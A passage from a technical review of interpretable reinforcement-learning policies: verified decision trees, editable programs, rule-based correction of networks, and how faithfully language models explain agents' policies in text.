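They count this as four rules with four conditions. If all four outcomes are equally common, a reader checks three conditions on average. The mixed version of NEXUS, in which a neural network chooses among the skills that the rules allow, has two rules with three conditions. NUDGE's policy for Seaquest has 16 rules with 46 conditions, and a reader checks 23.6 conditions on average.

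NUDGE needs more rules mainly because its rules control every movement, including aiming and dodging, which NEXUS leaves to its neural skills. "An enemy is near" also counts as one condition even though it includes a 40-pixel distance threshold. These counts therefore do not measure how readable the whole agent is. Emunds and colleagues leave a user study to future work.

GPT-4o used the game's manual to draft the skills, the rules and a reward for each skill, and the researchers then corrected the drafts. For Seaquest, they dropped a skill for avoiding obstacles, set the thresholds and changed the order of the rules. For Crafter, a game about gathering resources and making tools, they wrote the rewards by hand. The rules control a new agent and cannot explain an existing one, because they were not extracted from a trained network. People can read the rewards to see what each skill was trained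 to do, but they cannot see how it does it, because the skills are as opaque as any other network.

The table compares NEXUS with two ordinary deep networks, PPO and PQN (a variant of DQN), and with two systems that use hand-written logic. Progress in Kangaroo is the share of the level completed, and a value above 100% presumably means the agent went on to another level.

| Agent | Seaquest: score | Seaquest: divers | Divers, no enemies | Kangaroo: score | Kangaroo: progress | Progress, no enemies |
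|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 550 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, rules only | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1,030 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1,522 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 1,956 | 102% | 118% |

NEXUS did clearly better than the ordinary networks at the aim described in each game's manual. In Seaquest without enemies, the rules-only version rescued more than three times as many divers as in the normal game, while the ordinary networks rescued slightly fewer. In Kangaroo, however, removing the enemies reduced its progress from 84% to 52%. BlendRL did better than NEXUS on most of these measures, although its Seaquest results varied widely between runs. Emunds and colleagues attribute much of BlendRL's success in the simplified games to extensive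 hand-written logic, which takes more work to prepare than NEXUS's rules.

### What VIPER's proofs cover

A decision tree divides the possible states into regions and takes the same action throughout each region. This simple structure lets a computer check statements about every state, including states that never occur in a recording. Bastani and colleagues used this structure to prove three properties of trees extracted with VIPER.

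The strongest result is about a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to travel down the screen and back. The researchers wanted to prove that whenever the ball starts in the upper half, it returns there within 40 steps. If this is always true, the same argument applies from the new position, and the agent never loses.

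Within each region of states, the next state is a linear function of the current one, so the statement becomes a large combination of linear inequalities. A standard solver can then search for a starting state that makes it false. If none exists, the statement is proved for all infinitely many starting states. The search found a counterexample, a state from which the tree misses the ball. Making the paddle slightly longer removed the counterexample, but this changed the game rather than the policy.

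The cart-pole tree was proved stable, meaning that the system returns to balance from any state in a region around the balanced position. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the physics. Proving that a tree wins at Atari Pong was not possible because there were no equations for how the game moves from one state to the next. The Pong tree was instead proved robust, meaning that small changes to the input do not change the action.

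The invented Pong rule moves the paddle down as long as the difference between the two heights is above 0.05. In the state from the first section, the difference is 0.12. If each height can be wrong by up to ε, the difference can shrink to 0.12 − 2ε, so the action is robust to any error below 0.035, or about three pixels on an 84-pixel picture. INSIGHT's average error in Pong is smaller than this, although individual errors can be larger than the average.

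All of these proofs apply only to the tree, not to the network it copied. Even if the two agree in 99.9% of recorded states, the network may still miss the ball in a state where the tree returns it. Letting the tree overrule the network whenever they disagree would make every action the tree's, so the practical way to use the guarantee is to let the tree play. The proofs also assume that the tree receives correct positions, so they do not cover mistakes in perception.

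Neural networks can be verified directly if they are small enough. Kohler and colleagues verified the small networks in their comparison by checking whether any state in a given range could lead to an action in a given range. Verification time rose roughly exponentially as the networks became larger or slower to compute.

### Editing INTERPRETER's programs

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* tests whether people can improve an agent by editing its program. Its method, INTERPRETER, fits a decision tree whose tests can use the difference between two features, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. It then converts the tree into nested Python if-else statements and merges branches that make no difference. With 64 nodes, its programs matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games. They failed to control two of the simulated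 robots.

In Seaquest, the game rewards shooting enemies more readily than rescuing divers, so neither the network nor the program copied from it brought divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the start of the program, which moves the submarine up if the first diver variable has a positive horizontal position. The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. This percentage does not show how many divers the agent saved per game or how the edit affected its score.

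In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle, which the researchers replaced with the height of the ball. The edited program played about as well as before in the ordinary game and kept its performance when the opponent froze after returning the ball. The repair of SCoBots in the previous section had a similar effect, but required retraining the agent without the opponent in its input.

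For Tennis, no single program of up to 64 nodes played as well as the network. The researchers extracted a 32-node program for each side of the net and added a test that switches between them. Together, the two programs played better than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes. This edit required extracting new programs as well as changing a line.

These edits fix only the extracted copy of the policy, which then has to replace the network. The measured improvements are averages over games and come with no guarantee like VIPER's. However, the edited programs still consist of simple tests, so a solver could check them in the same way.

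### Correcting a network while it plays

Someone who wants to keep the network can add rules that correct it during play. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LEGIBLE.

The method first records 600 episodes of a DQN playing and extracts rules about what the network does and what it avoids. Each rule must be right at least 90% of the time and apply in at least 1% of situations. In Pac-Man, one such rule is "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". The researchers then supply a symmetry of the game. Here, rotating the scene by 90 degrees should rotate the action too, so the rule becomes four, one for each direction.

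Next, LEGIBLE enforces the new rules while the network plays. If all the rules that prescribe an action prescribe the same one, the agent takes it. Otherwise, LEGIBLE blocks the actions that the rules forbid, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest estimated value. If the return rises significantly, the network had learned the right behaviour in some situations but did not apply it in equivalent ones.

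In one Pac-Man level, the return rose when LEGIBLE enforced a rule against going north if there was a wall and no food in that direction, along with the rotated versions of the rule. The network had learned some of the rotated versions only in narrower forms, including one with six conditions, so the rule showed both what was wrong and how to correct it.

The researchers then combined the most useful rules for each agent. The table gives average returns for five trained networks per task and compares using the rules with training the network for twice as long.

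| Task | Network alone | With rules | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| Pac-Man, original size | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Highway | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 361 | 777 | 499 |

The rules helped more than extra training in all 11 tasks, including those not shown here. Tappler and colleagues report that the largest gain was 273%, in the fast highway task, but the averages for that task work out to a gain of about 303%. The paper does not explain the difference.

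The evidence that the rules found real gaps is weaker for the driving networks than for the Pac-Man ones. The significance test used a threshold of 0.05, so up to 5% of rule sets would pass by chance. In Pac-Man, 8% to 16% of the extracted rule sets raised the return significantly, compared with at most 4% of random ones. In three of the five driving tasks, random rules did better than extracted ones. The networks in those tasks may have had so many weaknesses that many interventions helped, or the chosen symmetries may not have suited the tasks.

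LEGIBLE's measured gain comes from using the network and the rules together. The network's weights do not change, so without the rules it makes the same mistakes as before. LEGIBLE also provides no proofs about the combined agent's behavior. An action that one rule forbids can still occur if another rule prescribes it, because the prescribing rule takes priority.

The method does not work well for correcting networks trained with PPO, but its rules can still suggest why such a network fails. The PPO agents in Pac-Man often ran into dangerous ghosts while chasing them. In the small level, 78% of the rules extracted from these agents mentioned ghosts, about the same as for the DQN agents. But only 21% mentioned whether a ghost was scared, and therefore safe to attack, compared with 60% for the DQN agents. This fits the PPO agents' behavior, but to confirm the explanation, the researchers would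 have to change whether a ghost is scared and observe how the network responds.

### Scoring explanations by the repairs they make possible

LEGIBLE shows that one kind of explanation can lead to a repair, but not whether a tree, a heat map or a program would have helped more. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark for making this comparison, EvalXRL, in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. The researchers break an agent on purpose, give it to a coding agent built on a language model, and measure how well the repaired agent performs. The coding agent can read the source code, run experiments and retrain the broken agent. It can also use the explanation method as often as its budget allows, for instance to test a new guess about the fault.

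The repair score is

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where each P is an agent's performance and the clean agent is one without the fault. If the clean agent earns 100, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 80, the score is 60/80 = 0.75. The coding agent might have repaired much of the damage without any explanation, so the benchmark subtracts the score it reaches with no explanation method. If that is 0.50, the method gets credit for 0.25. A second control gives the coding agent a plain description of the fault, which shows how much of the difficulty is in making the repair and how much in finding the cause.

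Two planned faults make an agent that collects treasure on a 6 × 6 grid stay near small treasures, worth 1, even though large ones are worth 10. The first lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3, so a large treasure five steps away is worth 10 × 0.3⁵ = 0.02 to the agent, less than the 0.3² = 0.09 for a small one two steps away. The second cuts the reward for large treasures from 10 to 1.5. Decision trees copied from the two agents could look much the same. They would describe the behaviour correctly, but the coding agent would still have to search the training code for the cause.

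Rachum and colleagues expect some explanations to make repairs worse, for example by drawing attention to a real symptom that has little to do with the cause. They also acknowledge that an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person, and suggest interviewing about 12 experienced programmers to measure the difference. Other kinds of explanation have shown encouraging results in studies with people. In one study they describe, people looked at altered game states from a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship, and the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

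The paper presents a design and three hypotheses but no results, and leaves the pilot to a follow-up. The first round is to cover three or four methods, starting with those that split up the reward or compare alternative actions. Decision trees and programs come later on the list, so the first results may not show whether a symbolic policy helps anyone repair a network.

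## How do language models turn a symbolic policy into text?

A short equation or tree means little to someone who does not know which variable stands for which object. A language model can link the variables to the objects and describe the policy in ordinary sentences, but only with the right information. When Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4 only INSIGHT's equations, it produced little more than a statement that the policy was complex and combined its inputs in non-linear ways. With a longer prompt, it produced specific claims about when the agent moves up, moves down or stays.

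### INSIGHT's prompts

The longer prompt first explains that the agent controls the right paddle, that both paddles move only vertically, how a player earns a point and what each action does. It then describes the variables and their coordinate system, in which the origin is the top left corner of the screen, vertical positions increase downwards and every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The variable y_agent_4 is the vertical position of the agent's paddle in the current frame, and y_agent_1 is its position three steps earlier, so the model can work out how an object is moving.

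Luo and colleagues call this step concept grounding. GPT-4 never sees the screen, though, and has to trust the variable names in the prompt.

Next come the equations and the instructions for analysing them in three steps:

1. Work out how the coordinates affect the intermediate variables, which are the sums that INSIGHT squares, cubes or multiplies.
2. Work out how the intermediate variables affect the score for each action.
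3. Summarize the findings.

The prompt published in the appendix differs slightly because its Pong policy has no intermediate variables. With this prompt, the model goes from coordinates to scores, then to probabilities. It analyses the three movements one at a time, then writes a summary that must be consistent with its analysis.

A list of rules limits what the language model may claim. It can use its knowledge of the game's goal, but its conclusions about the policy must follow from the mathematics. It must also account for the size of each coefficient and the fact that the probabilities add up to one. Another rule is that raising an action's score only "might" make the action more likely, since the other scores may rise by more. Luo and colleagues report that the rules brought the explanations closer to the policy's actual behaviour in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

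### GPT-4's account of a Pong policy

The policy that Luo and colleagues print in their main example has four intermediate variables. Here are the shortest of the three that depend on the coordinates and the three action scores:

```
t4 = (0.11 x_agent,1 + 0.24 x_agent,2 + 0.17 x_agent,3
      + 0.14 x_agent,4 + 0.013 x_opponent,4
      + 0.37 y_agent,1 + 0.15 y_agent,2 + 0.085 y_agent,4
      + 0.51 y_opponent,1 + 0.013 y_opponent,2 + 1.0)³

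stay: −0.15 t1 − 0.53 t2 + 0.24 t3 + 0.31  t4
up:   −1.1  t1 + 0.15 t2 − 0.21 t3 − 0.041 t4
down:  1.3  t1 + 0.95 t2 + 0.11 t3 − 0.32  t4
```

Of the others, t1 is the square of a sum with 22 coordinates, t2 is always 1, and t3 is the cube of a sum with 16 coordinates. The policy is simpler than it looks because the paddles never move sideways, so their horizontal positions are constants. With the agent's paddle at 0.9 and the opponent's at 0.1, the first five terms of t4 and the final 1.0 add up to about 1.6. The rest of t4 depends on the heights of the two paddles. The ball does not appear in t4, and its largest coefficient in t1 or t3 is 0.018.

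GPT-4 correctly left the ball out of its list of important variables. For staying still, it named the opponent's height in the first frame and the agent's height in the latest one. The opponent's height is important, but Luo and colleagues wrongly attribute this to its coefficient of −0.13 in t1. With the paddles at the horizontal positions above and every other coordinate at 0.5, a small change in the opponent's height affects the score for staying more than 25 times as much through t4, where its coefficient is 0.51, as through t1.

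Luo and colleagues doubt one of GPT-4's claims, that "up" is less likely when the agent's paddle is already high or moving upwards. They accept this for t3 but find it hard to tell how t1 changes when the paddle rises.

The direction can be worked out. The sum inside t1 has a constant of −0.95, and its only positive term is at most 0.36, so the sum is always negative. Raising the paddle brings the sum closer to zero, which makes t1 smaller and the score for "up" larger. t3 has the opposite effect on the score, so the net effect depends on which of the two is stronger.

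A few calculated cases can test this. With the coordinates above, applying softmax to the printed scores gives "up" a probability of 2.1%. If the agent's paddle is higher on the screen, at 0.3 in all four frames, the probability drops to 0.6%, as GPT-4's text implies. If the paddle is at 0.5 but has just risen there from 0.65 in equal steps, the probability is 3.0%. In these cases, GPT-4's sentence was right about the paddle's height but wrong about its movement.

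Luo and colleagues (2024) prompt GPT-4 to reason about the equations in words. A language model that can run code could evaluate the policy on thousands of states before writing anything.

### Explaining a single move

To explain one decision, INSIGHT's prompt adds the value of every coordinate, the action the agent took and a gradient for each coordinate. The gradient measures how much the logarithm of the action's probability changes when that coordinate changes slightly. In the invented equation from the section on joint training, "down" had a probability of 0.83 when the ball was 0.12 below the paddle. The gradient with respect to the ball's height is about 4.7 at that point. If the ball drops by another 0.01, the probability rises to 0.86.

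In the published example, the agent moved up. GPT-4's explanation correctly described the ball as rising, based on the change in its vertical coordinate from 0.83 to 0.70. It also identified the opponent's paddle as a greater influence than the ball, because the gradients were around 10⁻⁸ for the paddle and 10⁻¹⁰ for the ball. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent exploits the opponent's fixed way of playing, which fits the Pong results with hidden and frozen opponents.

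All of these gradients are extremely small, which matters for the explanation. For a softmax policy, the gradient for "up" with respect to a coordinate x is

∂ log π(up|s)/∂x = Σₐ π(a|s) (∂z_up/∂x − ∂z_a/∂x)

where z_a is the score of action a. The term for "up" itself is zero. If the other actions have a combined probability of about 10⁻⁸, every gradient shrinks by roughly that factor. The gradients can still rank the coordinates, but no slight change to any of them would have altered this move. The opponent's paddle could matter if it were somewhere else entirely, and testing that would require moving it and running the policy again.

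GPT-4 wrongly described the agent's own paddle as trending downwards, an error that Luo and colleagues say may have come from fluctuations in the predicted coordinates. The perception problem is even clearer in the decision prompt in their appendix, which gives the paddle's height as 1.0 in three consecutive frames and 0.0 in the fourth, as if the paddle had jumped from the bottom of the screen to the top in one step. The rules require the model to base its explanation entirely on the equations, values and gradients, and do not ask it to question an impossible value.

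The conclusion of the published explanation also departs from the analysis before it. Its first reason for moving up is that the ball is rising, although the ball is only a minor influence according to the analysis. Another is that the paddle has to move up to intercept the ball. These are good reasons for a person to move up in Pong, but they probably come from the description of the game, since nothing in the equation represents the goal of hitting the ball.

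### Translating a decision path

A decision tree gives the language model less mathematics to interpret. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use DAgger to distil an agent into a decision tree, which they need to do only once. For each explanation, they take only the tests on the decision path for the current state, turn them into sentences with a fixed template, and give those sentences to the language model.

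When the ball is 0.12 below the paddle, a template might turn the invented Pong rule into "The ball is more than 0.05 below the paddle." The path through even a deep tree is short, so its text fits easily into a prompt.

The prompt has four parts:

- a description of the environment, including the states and actions
- a description of the information in a decision path
- a few example explanations
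- the path and action to explain

Only the last part changes between requests, and the program fills it in automatically. The method needs the agent to label new states for DAgger, but it does not need the network's weights.

The team's search-and-rescue example shows what a path can add to a record of the agent's moves. Two agents, an engineer and a medic, cooperate on a grid of rooms. The engineer clears rubble and the medic treats the victims underneath. One version of the engineer, called Rescue, clears rubble as soon as it finds any. Another, called Search, explores all the rooms first. In one state, both versions move east, so knowing the state and the action isn't enough to tell which version is acting.

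The decision paths for Rescue and Search differ even when both lead to the same move. The path for Rescue mostly checks for rubble, and the path for Search mostly checks whether rooms have been explored, so the language model explains the move differently in each case. Zhang and colleagues reason that if the Search agent checks only for unexplored rooms while rubble is in view, it is currently prioritizing exploration.

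This inference depends on the tree testing the same features that the agent uses, but a tree can match the agent's actions while testing different features, as the two Pong rules showed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree does not explicitly model causes, and describe the paths as a basis for inferring possible intent. The agents in their experiments followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers could check the explanation against the known intent, but nobody knows a trained network's intent in advance.

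### Summarizing recorded behaviour

The language model can also work without a symbolic policy. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) give it a written log of what the agent saw and did. Two captioners produce the log, one for observations and one for actions. An entry might describe a locked door ahead and a key to the left, followed by the action "move forward". They recorded 50 episodes for each agent in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to describe the agent's overall strategy.

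The model's answers vary, so the researchers generated ten summaries and converted each into a vector that represents its meaning. They then chose the summary whose vector was fifth closest to the average. Summaries closer to the average tend to be more general, so the fifth is a compromise between general and specific. This method does not test whether the summary is correct.

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the method that can handle logs too long for one prompt. The language model summarizes separate parts of the log, then summarizes the summaries. This made it possible to describe agents in Crafter, where an episode can last hundreds of steps.

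Some of the summaries pick out patterns that would be hard to spot in single decisions. One agent had to find a key and unlock a door but could see only a 3 × 3 area. The summary described a "right-wall method", in which the agent walks forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns. A decision path would explain each turn separately, leaving the reader to notice the pattern. But the log shows only that the agent's route looks like this method. A network that had memorized suitable turns for common room layouts could produce the same log.

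One of the agents tested in Crafter picks every action uniformly at random. The language model's summary of this agent correctly reports repeated failed attempts at crafting and poor survival. But it also describes the behaviour as predictable, attributes the failures to a lack of understanding, and states that the agent does not learn from its mistakes. The agent actually fails because it ignores what it sees. In a simpler MiniGrid task, the summary of a random agent did describe its behaviour as unstructured.

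Another summary described an agent that has to cross a grid with walls. It included the claim that the agent often checks its path and the neighbouring squares for walls, which all the expert reviewers rejected. The log contains moves and visible objects but no record of the agent checking anything, so it could not have supported the claim.

### Calling tools and running simulations

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the user ask a question and has a language model choose the method of explanation. The example agent uses a neural network policy to control two pumps that move water between four tanks, and it must keep the levels in the lower two on target. The system uses GPT-4.1 in five roles. A coordinator picks a tool, an explainer interprets the output, and a coder, an evaluator and a debugger write and check any new programs that the question requires.

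One tool estimates how much each input contributes to the network's action. A second divides the expected return by source and by time:

Q(s,a) = E[Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ r_{t,k}]

where k runs over the parts of the reward, such as one part for each tank's level. The coder rewrites the reward function so that it returns the parts separately, and a simulator runs the policy forward to find out when each reward arrives. Kim and colleagues call these expected outcomes, but the expectation comes from the simulator and need not match what the network's own value estimates would give.

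The other tools are counterfactuals, which show what would have happened under different actions. A user can ask for a specific action over a period, or for a style such as "more conservative". For the latter, the language model chooses a number α and changes the recorded actions with

new action = previous new action + α × (recorded action − previous new action)

Suppose the agent raised a pump from 5 volts to 7 and kept it there for another step. Setting α = 0.5 makes the rise more gradual, with voltages of 5, 6 and 6.5, while α = 1.5 makes it overshoot, with voltages of 5, 8 and 6.5. The user can also ask for a completely different strategy, such as a controller that only switches a pump on or off. The coder writes the controller in Python, and if the code fails to run or does not match the request, the debugger sends instructions for another attempt.

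Such a comparison can show that a conservative policy would have let a tank run low, but not that the network considered that policy and rejected it for that reason.

AXIS, the system that Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, developed, gives the language model more control over the investigation. A user asks why a simulated car acted as it did, and the language model questions the driving simulator before it answers. It can make four kinds of query:

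| Query | Effect |
|---|---|
| add | Puts in another vehicle with a given starting point and destination |
| remove | Takes a vehicle out from the start |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre at a given time |
| what | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

After each query, the simulator returns the new positions, manoeuvres and rewards as text, and the model drafts an explanation. It can then send another query or stop and write a final explanation from all the information it has collected. According to Gyevnár and colleagues, the models concentrated on "remove" and "whatif", the two queries best suited to finding causes.

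These two queries answer different questions. Suppose a car stops at a junction and the user asks why. If the model removes an approaching van and the car no longer stops, the van's presence affected the car's decision. This is an intervention test, and its result comes from the policy itself. If the model instead forces the car to drive on, making it hit the van, the simulation shows that stopping was wise but not why the car stopped. The car might have stopped because of a rule to stop at every junction.

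The cars in these experiments chose their actions with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates possible futures, not deep networks. But AXIS requires only a simulator and a policy whose actions it can override, so it should also work for many deep reinforcement learning agents. For the Pong network, the obvious query would be to remove the opponent, although the language model would have to generate it.

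### What each method lets the text claim

The table lists what the language model receives in each case and the kind of statement that this evidence best supports.

| Method | What the language model receives | Best-supported statements |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT | Equations, and for one move the coordinates, action and gradients | What the equation computes |
| Decision path | The tests a surrogate tree applies in one state, and the action | Why the tree chooses this action |
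| SySLLM | Captions of observations and actions, with rewards | What the agent did in the recorded episodes |
| TalkToAgent | Importance scores, predicted rewards and alternative runs | Which inputs affect the network's output, and what other actions would lead to |
| AXIS | Positions, manoeuvres, and the results of simulations it requests | How the agent's actions change when the scene changes |

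INSIGHT's policy explanation has no record of complete games, so it cannot show how often the agent does something. For example, an equation may favour "up" when the opponent's paddle is near the top of the screen, but the paddle may rarely go there. SySLLM can count events but has no access to the calculation behind them. Combining a record of games with the policy would address both limitations, and a system like TalkToAgent could include each as a tool.

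A statement about the policy's calculation must also name the right subject. A decision path directly supports the sentence "The tree moves east because a room is unexplored." It supports "The engineer moves east because a room is unexplored" only if the tree is faithful to the engineer. Language models tend to write the second kind of sentence because the prompt asks them to explain the agent.

Statements about intent go furthest beyond the evidence. None of the five methods gives the language model a representation of a goal from inside a network, such as the planned routes that Bush and colleagues found in Sokoban agents. The model has to infer the goal from the tests in a tree, past behaviour or the purpose of the task. Inferring it from the task's purpose requires no information about the agent, so a statement like "The paddle moves up to intercept the ball" would suit almost any competent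 Pong player.

An inferred goal is still useful if it predicts what the agent will do next. In the search-and-rescue example, an engineer that intends to explore should leave the rubble and go on to an unvisited room, while one that intends to rescue should clear the rubble. Watching the engineer's next few moves can therefore show that one of the two explanations of its move east is wrong.

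## Is the text true to the policy it describes?

Luo and colleagues published examples of GPT-4's explanations and pointed out mistakes in them, but left measuring accuracy to future work. The later user study of INTERPRETER included INSIGHT, but participants rated INSIGHT's policy, not GPT-4's text. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from other systems and is sparse. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) still describes evaluation in this field as limited.

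A text can be inaccurate even when the policy it describes is readable. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tested two language models on behaviour trees, which are readable programs for controlling robots. The prompts contained all the necessary information, yet even the larger model had a low success rate at finding the true cause of a decision.

### Scoring explanations of decision paths

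Zhang and colleagues tested their method in three environments: the search-and-rescue task, Pac-Man, and BabyAI, a grid where the agent has to reach a red ball among other objects. They wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew each agent's true strategy and goal. The language model explained single moves when given the decision path, a sample of the agent's states and actions, or neither.

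In the search-and-rescue task, a human expert checked 20 GPT-4 explanations for each combination of condition, strategy and type of state. GPT-4 also had to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. In "long-term" states, the agent needs more than one step to reach its goal, and in "short-term" states, the current step achieves it. In "ambiguous" states, the Rescue and Search strategies lead to the same move now but different moves afterwards. An agent with the "Fixed" strategy follows a set route and ignores everything else.

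| Strategy and state | Strategy identified: path | Sample | Neither | Next action predicted: path | Sample | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 70% | 75% | 25% | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue, short-term | 100% | 75% | 90% | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Search, long-term | 90% | 40% | 20% | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Search, short-term | 100% | 70% | 40% | 80% | 45% | 50% |
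| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% | 40% | 65% | 35% |

The path's contribution is clearest in the ambiguous states. Without it, GPT-4 usually described the agent as a rescuer, which was right for Rescue agents and always wrong for Search agents. A study of Rescue agents alone would have found 70% accuracy, even though the explanations used no information about the agent's behaviour. With 20 explanations per cell, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 97%, and a score of 0% with a true rate of up to 16%. The difference for Search agents is therefore real, but many of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

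The path was less helpful for identifying the agent's exact destination. For Search agents, GPT-4 named the right room in only 25% of long-term states and 35% of ambiguous ones. For Rescue agents in short-term states, it predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that a path contains only the tests behind the current move, so it rarely has enough information to predict what comes next once that move has achieved the goal.

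Language models also produce invented facts, called hallucinations. In the study, GPT-4 hallucinated much less when given the path. Giving it a sample of states and actions sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no information, apparently because its answers were more cautious without any. The hallucination rate was not significantly correlated with how accurately GPT-4 predicted the agent's actions.

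Two features of the experiment probably raised the scores. The prompt contained a worked example of each of the three strategies, so GPT-4 had already seen a description of every possible answer. The system produced an explanation only when the decision tree chose the same action as the policy. The trees matched the policy in 83% to 100% of decisions in search and rescue, 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI. A quarter of BabyAI decisions would therefore get no explanation, and these may be the hardest to explain.

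The hand-written policies don't settle the most important question about neural networks, which is whether the tree captures how they choose actions. Each of these agents followed an easily named strategy based on facts the tree could also test, such as which rooms contain rubble. A trained network might mix exploring with rescuing, use its memory, or react to something that merely accompanies rubble. The tree could then match the network's actions using rules the network doesn't follow, and GPT-4 would turn those rules into a clear but false explanation.

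### Can readers spot false statements?

Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched a search-and-rescue agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Each explanation came from a language model given the decision path, a language model given sampled states and actions, a template that listed the tests on the path, or a human expert.

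Participants made correct predictions more often with path-based explanations than with sample-based ones, the template or no explanation. Path-based explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4, 14 or 18, depending on the comparison, although the paper's main text and appendix differ on which number belongs to which comparison. Multiplying the odds by 4 would raise a 50% chance of being right to 80%. Participants predicted about as well with these explanations as with the human expert's, but only 16 pairs of answers differed between the two, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. When participants compared the two directly, they preferred the expert's text.

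Participants also marked anything they thought was false or illogical. Their marks were not significantly related to the actual hallucinations, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect them. But the estimated odds ratio of 1.62 is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 10, so participants may have had some ability to detect false statements.

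Other results from the study also suggest that readers are poor at judging whether an explanation is accurate. Some readers marked errors in the template texts, which contained none. In interviews, some said they had noticed that a sample-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

Templates avoid hallucination because they are fixed sentences with blanks to fill in. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use them to explain teams of agents that each follow their own policy. For each recorded episode, their method draws a diagram of which agents completed which tasks and in what order. They prove that the diagram includes every agent's full sequence of tasks and never contradicts its order. Templates then turn diagrams from many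 episodes into answers, such as that task A must be complete before two robots can do task C, and that task B may also need to be complete first.

In a study with 21 people, these answers led to significantly more correct predictions than an older method's answers for all three types of question. Templates had weak results in the search-and-rescue study, perhaps because they listed every test on a path, and one published path contains 32 facts. Boggess and colleagues instead first reduce the conditions to a minimal logical formula. The "must" in their answers still depends on the simulated episodes, so a new episode could contradict it, and the proof does not cover why an agent chose a task.

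### Expert and user ratings of SySLLM

Admoni and colleagues evaluated SySLLM's summaries by comparing them with summaries written by experts. The experts, graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning, watched two minutes of video of each agent and wrote summaries, three for each agent. The researchers split all the summaries into individual claims. A match counted as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and no match as 0.

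Recall is the share of an expert's points that SySLLM's summary covered, with a partial match counted as half. Precision is the share of SySLLM's points that the experts accepted, including points they had not made themselves. Over eight agents, recall averaged 0.840 and precision 0.839. Agreement between the experts' ratings, corrected for chance, was 0.72.

These scores measure agreement about visible behaviour, which does not always show whether an explanation is right. The summary of the random Crafter agent had the highest precision, 0.929, even though it called the agent's behaviour predictable. Asking experts whether they agree with a ready-made statement may also make them more likely to accept it.

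In a separate study, 192 people compared SySLLM's text with video clips of important moments selected by another method, HIGHLIGHTS. The study used three agents from MiniGrid's door-unlocking task. Participants rated the text higher on all eight measures, including clarity and perceived accuracy, and 75.5% preferred it to the clips.

But when participants had to recognize an agent by matching a summary to one of three short videos, they were not significantly more accurate with text than with clips, though both beat guessing. For the agent with a narrow field of view, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. The preference for text is good evidence that the summaries are pleasant to use, but it is little evidence that they are faithful to the policy. The added confidence is a risk if a summary is wrong.

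One participant praised the text for explaining why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. But the language model had inferred that explanation from a log of moves, and nobody had checked whether it was why the network turned.

### Language models as judges

Language models can grade far more explanations than human experts. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the explanations from their three conditions for 100 decisions in each setting. They gave it a true account of the agent's goal and strategy, written by a program, and presented the explanations in random order. GPT-4o usually ranked the path-based explanation first, whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 or Starling had written it. The exceptions include GPT-4's explanations of Pac-Man. There, the explanation written without any information about the agent's behaviour ranked first for correctness 40% of the time, compared with 32%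 for the path-based one.

Such a ranking does not show that the top-ranked explanation is correct, since all three could be wrong. It also requires a true account of the policy, which nobody has for a trained network. Without one, a judge can assess little more than plausibility.

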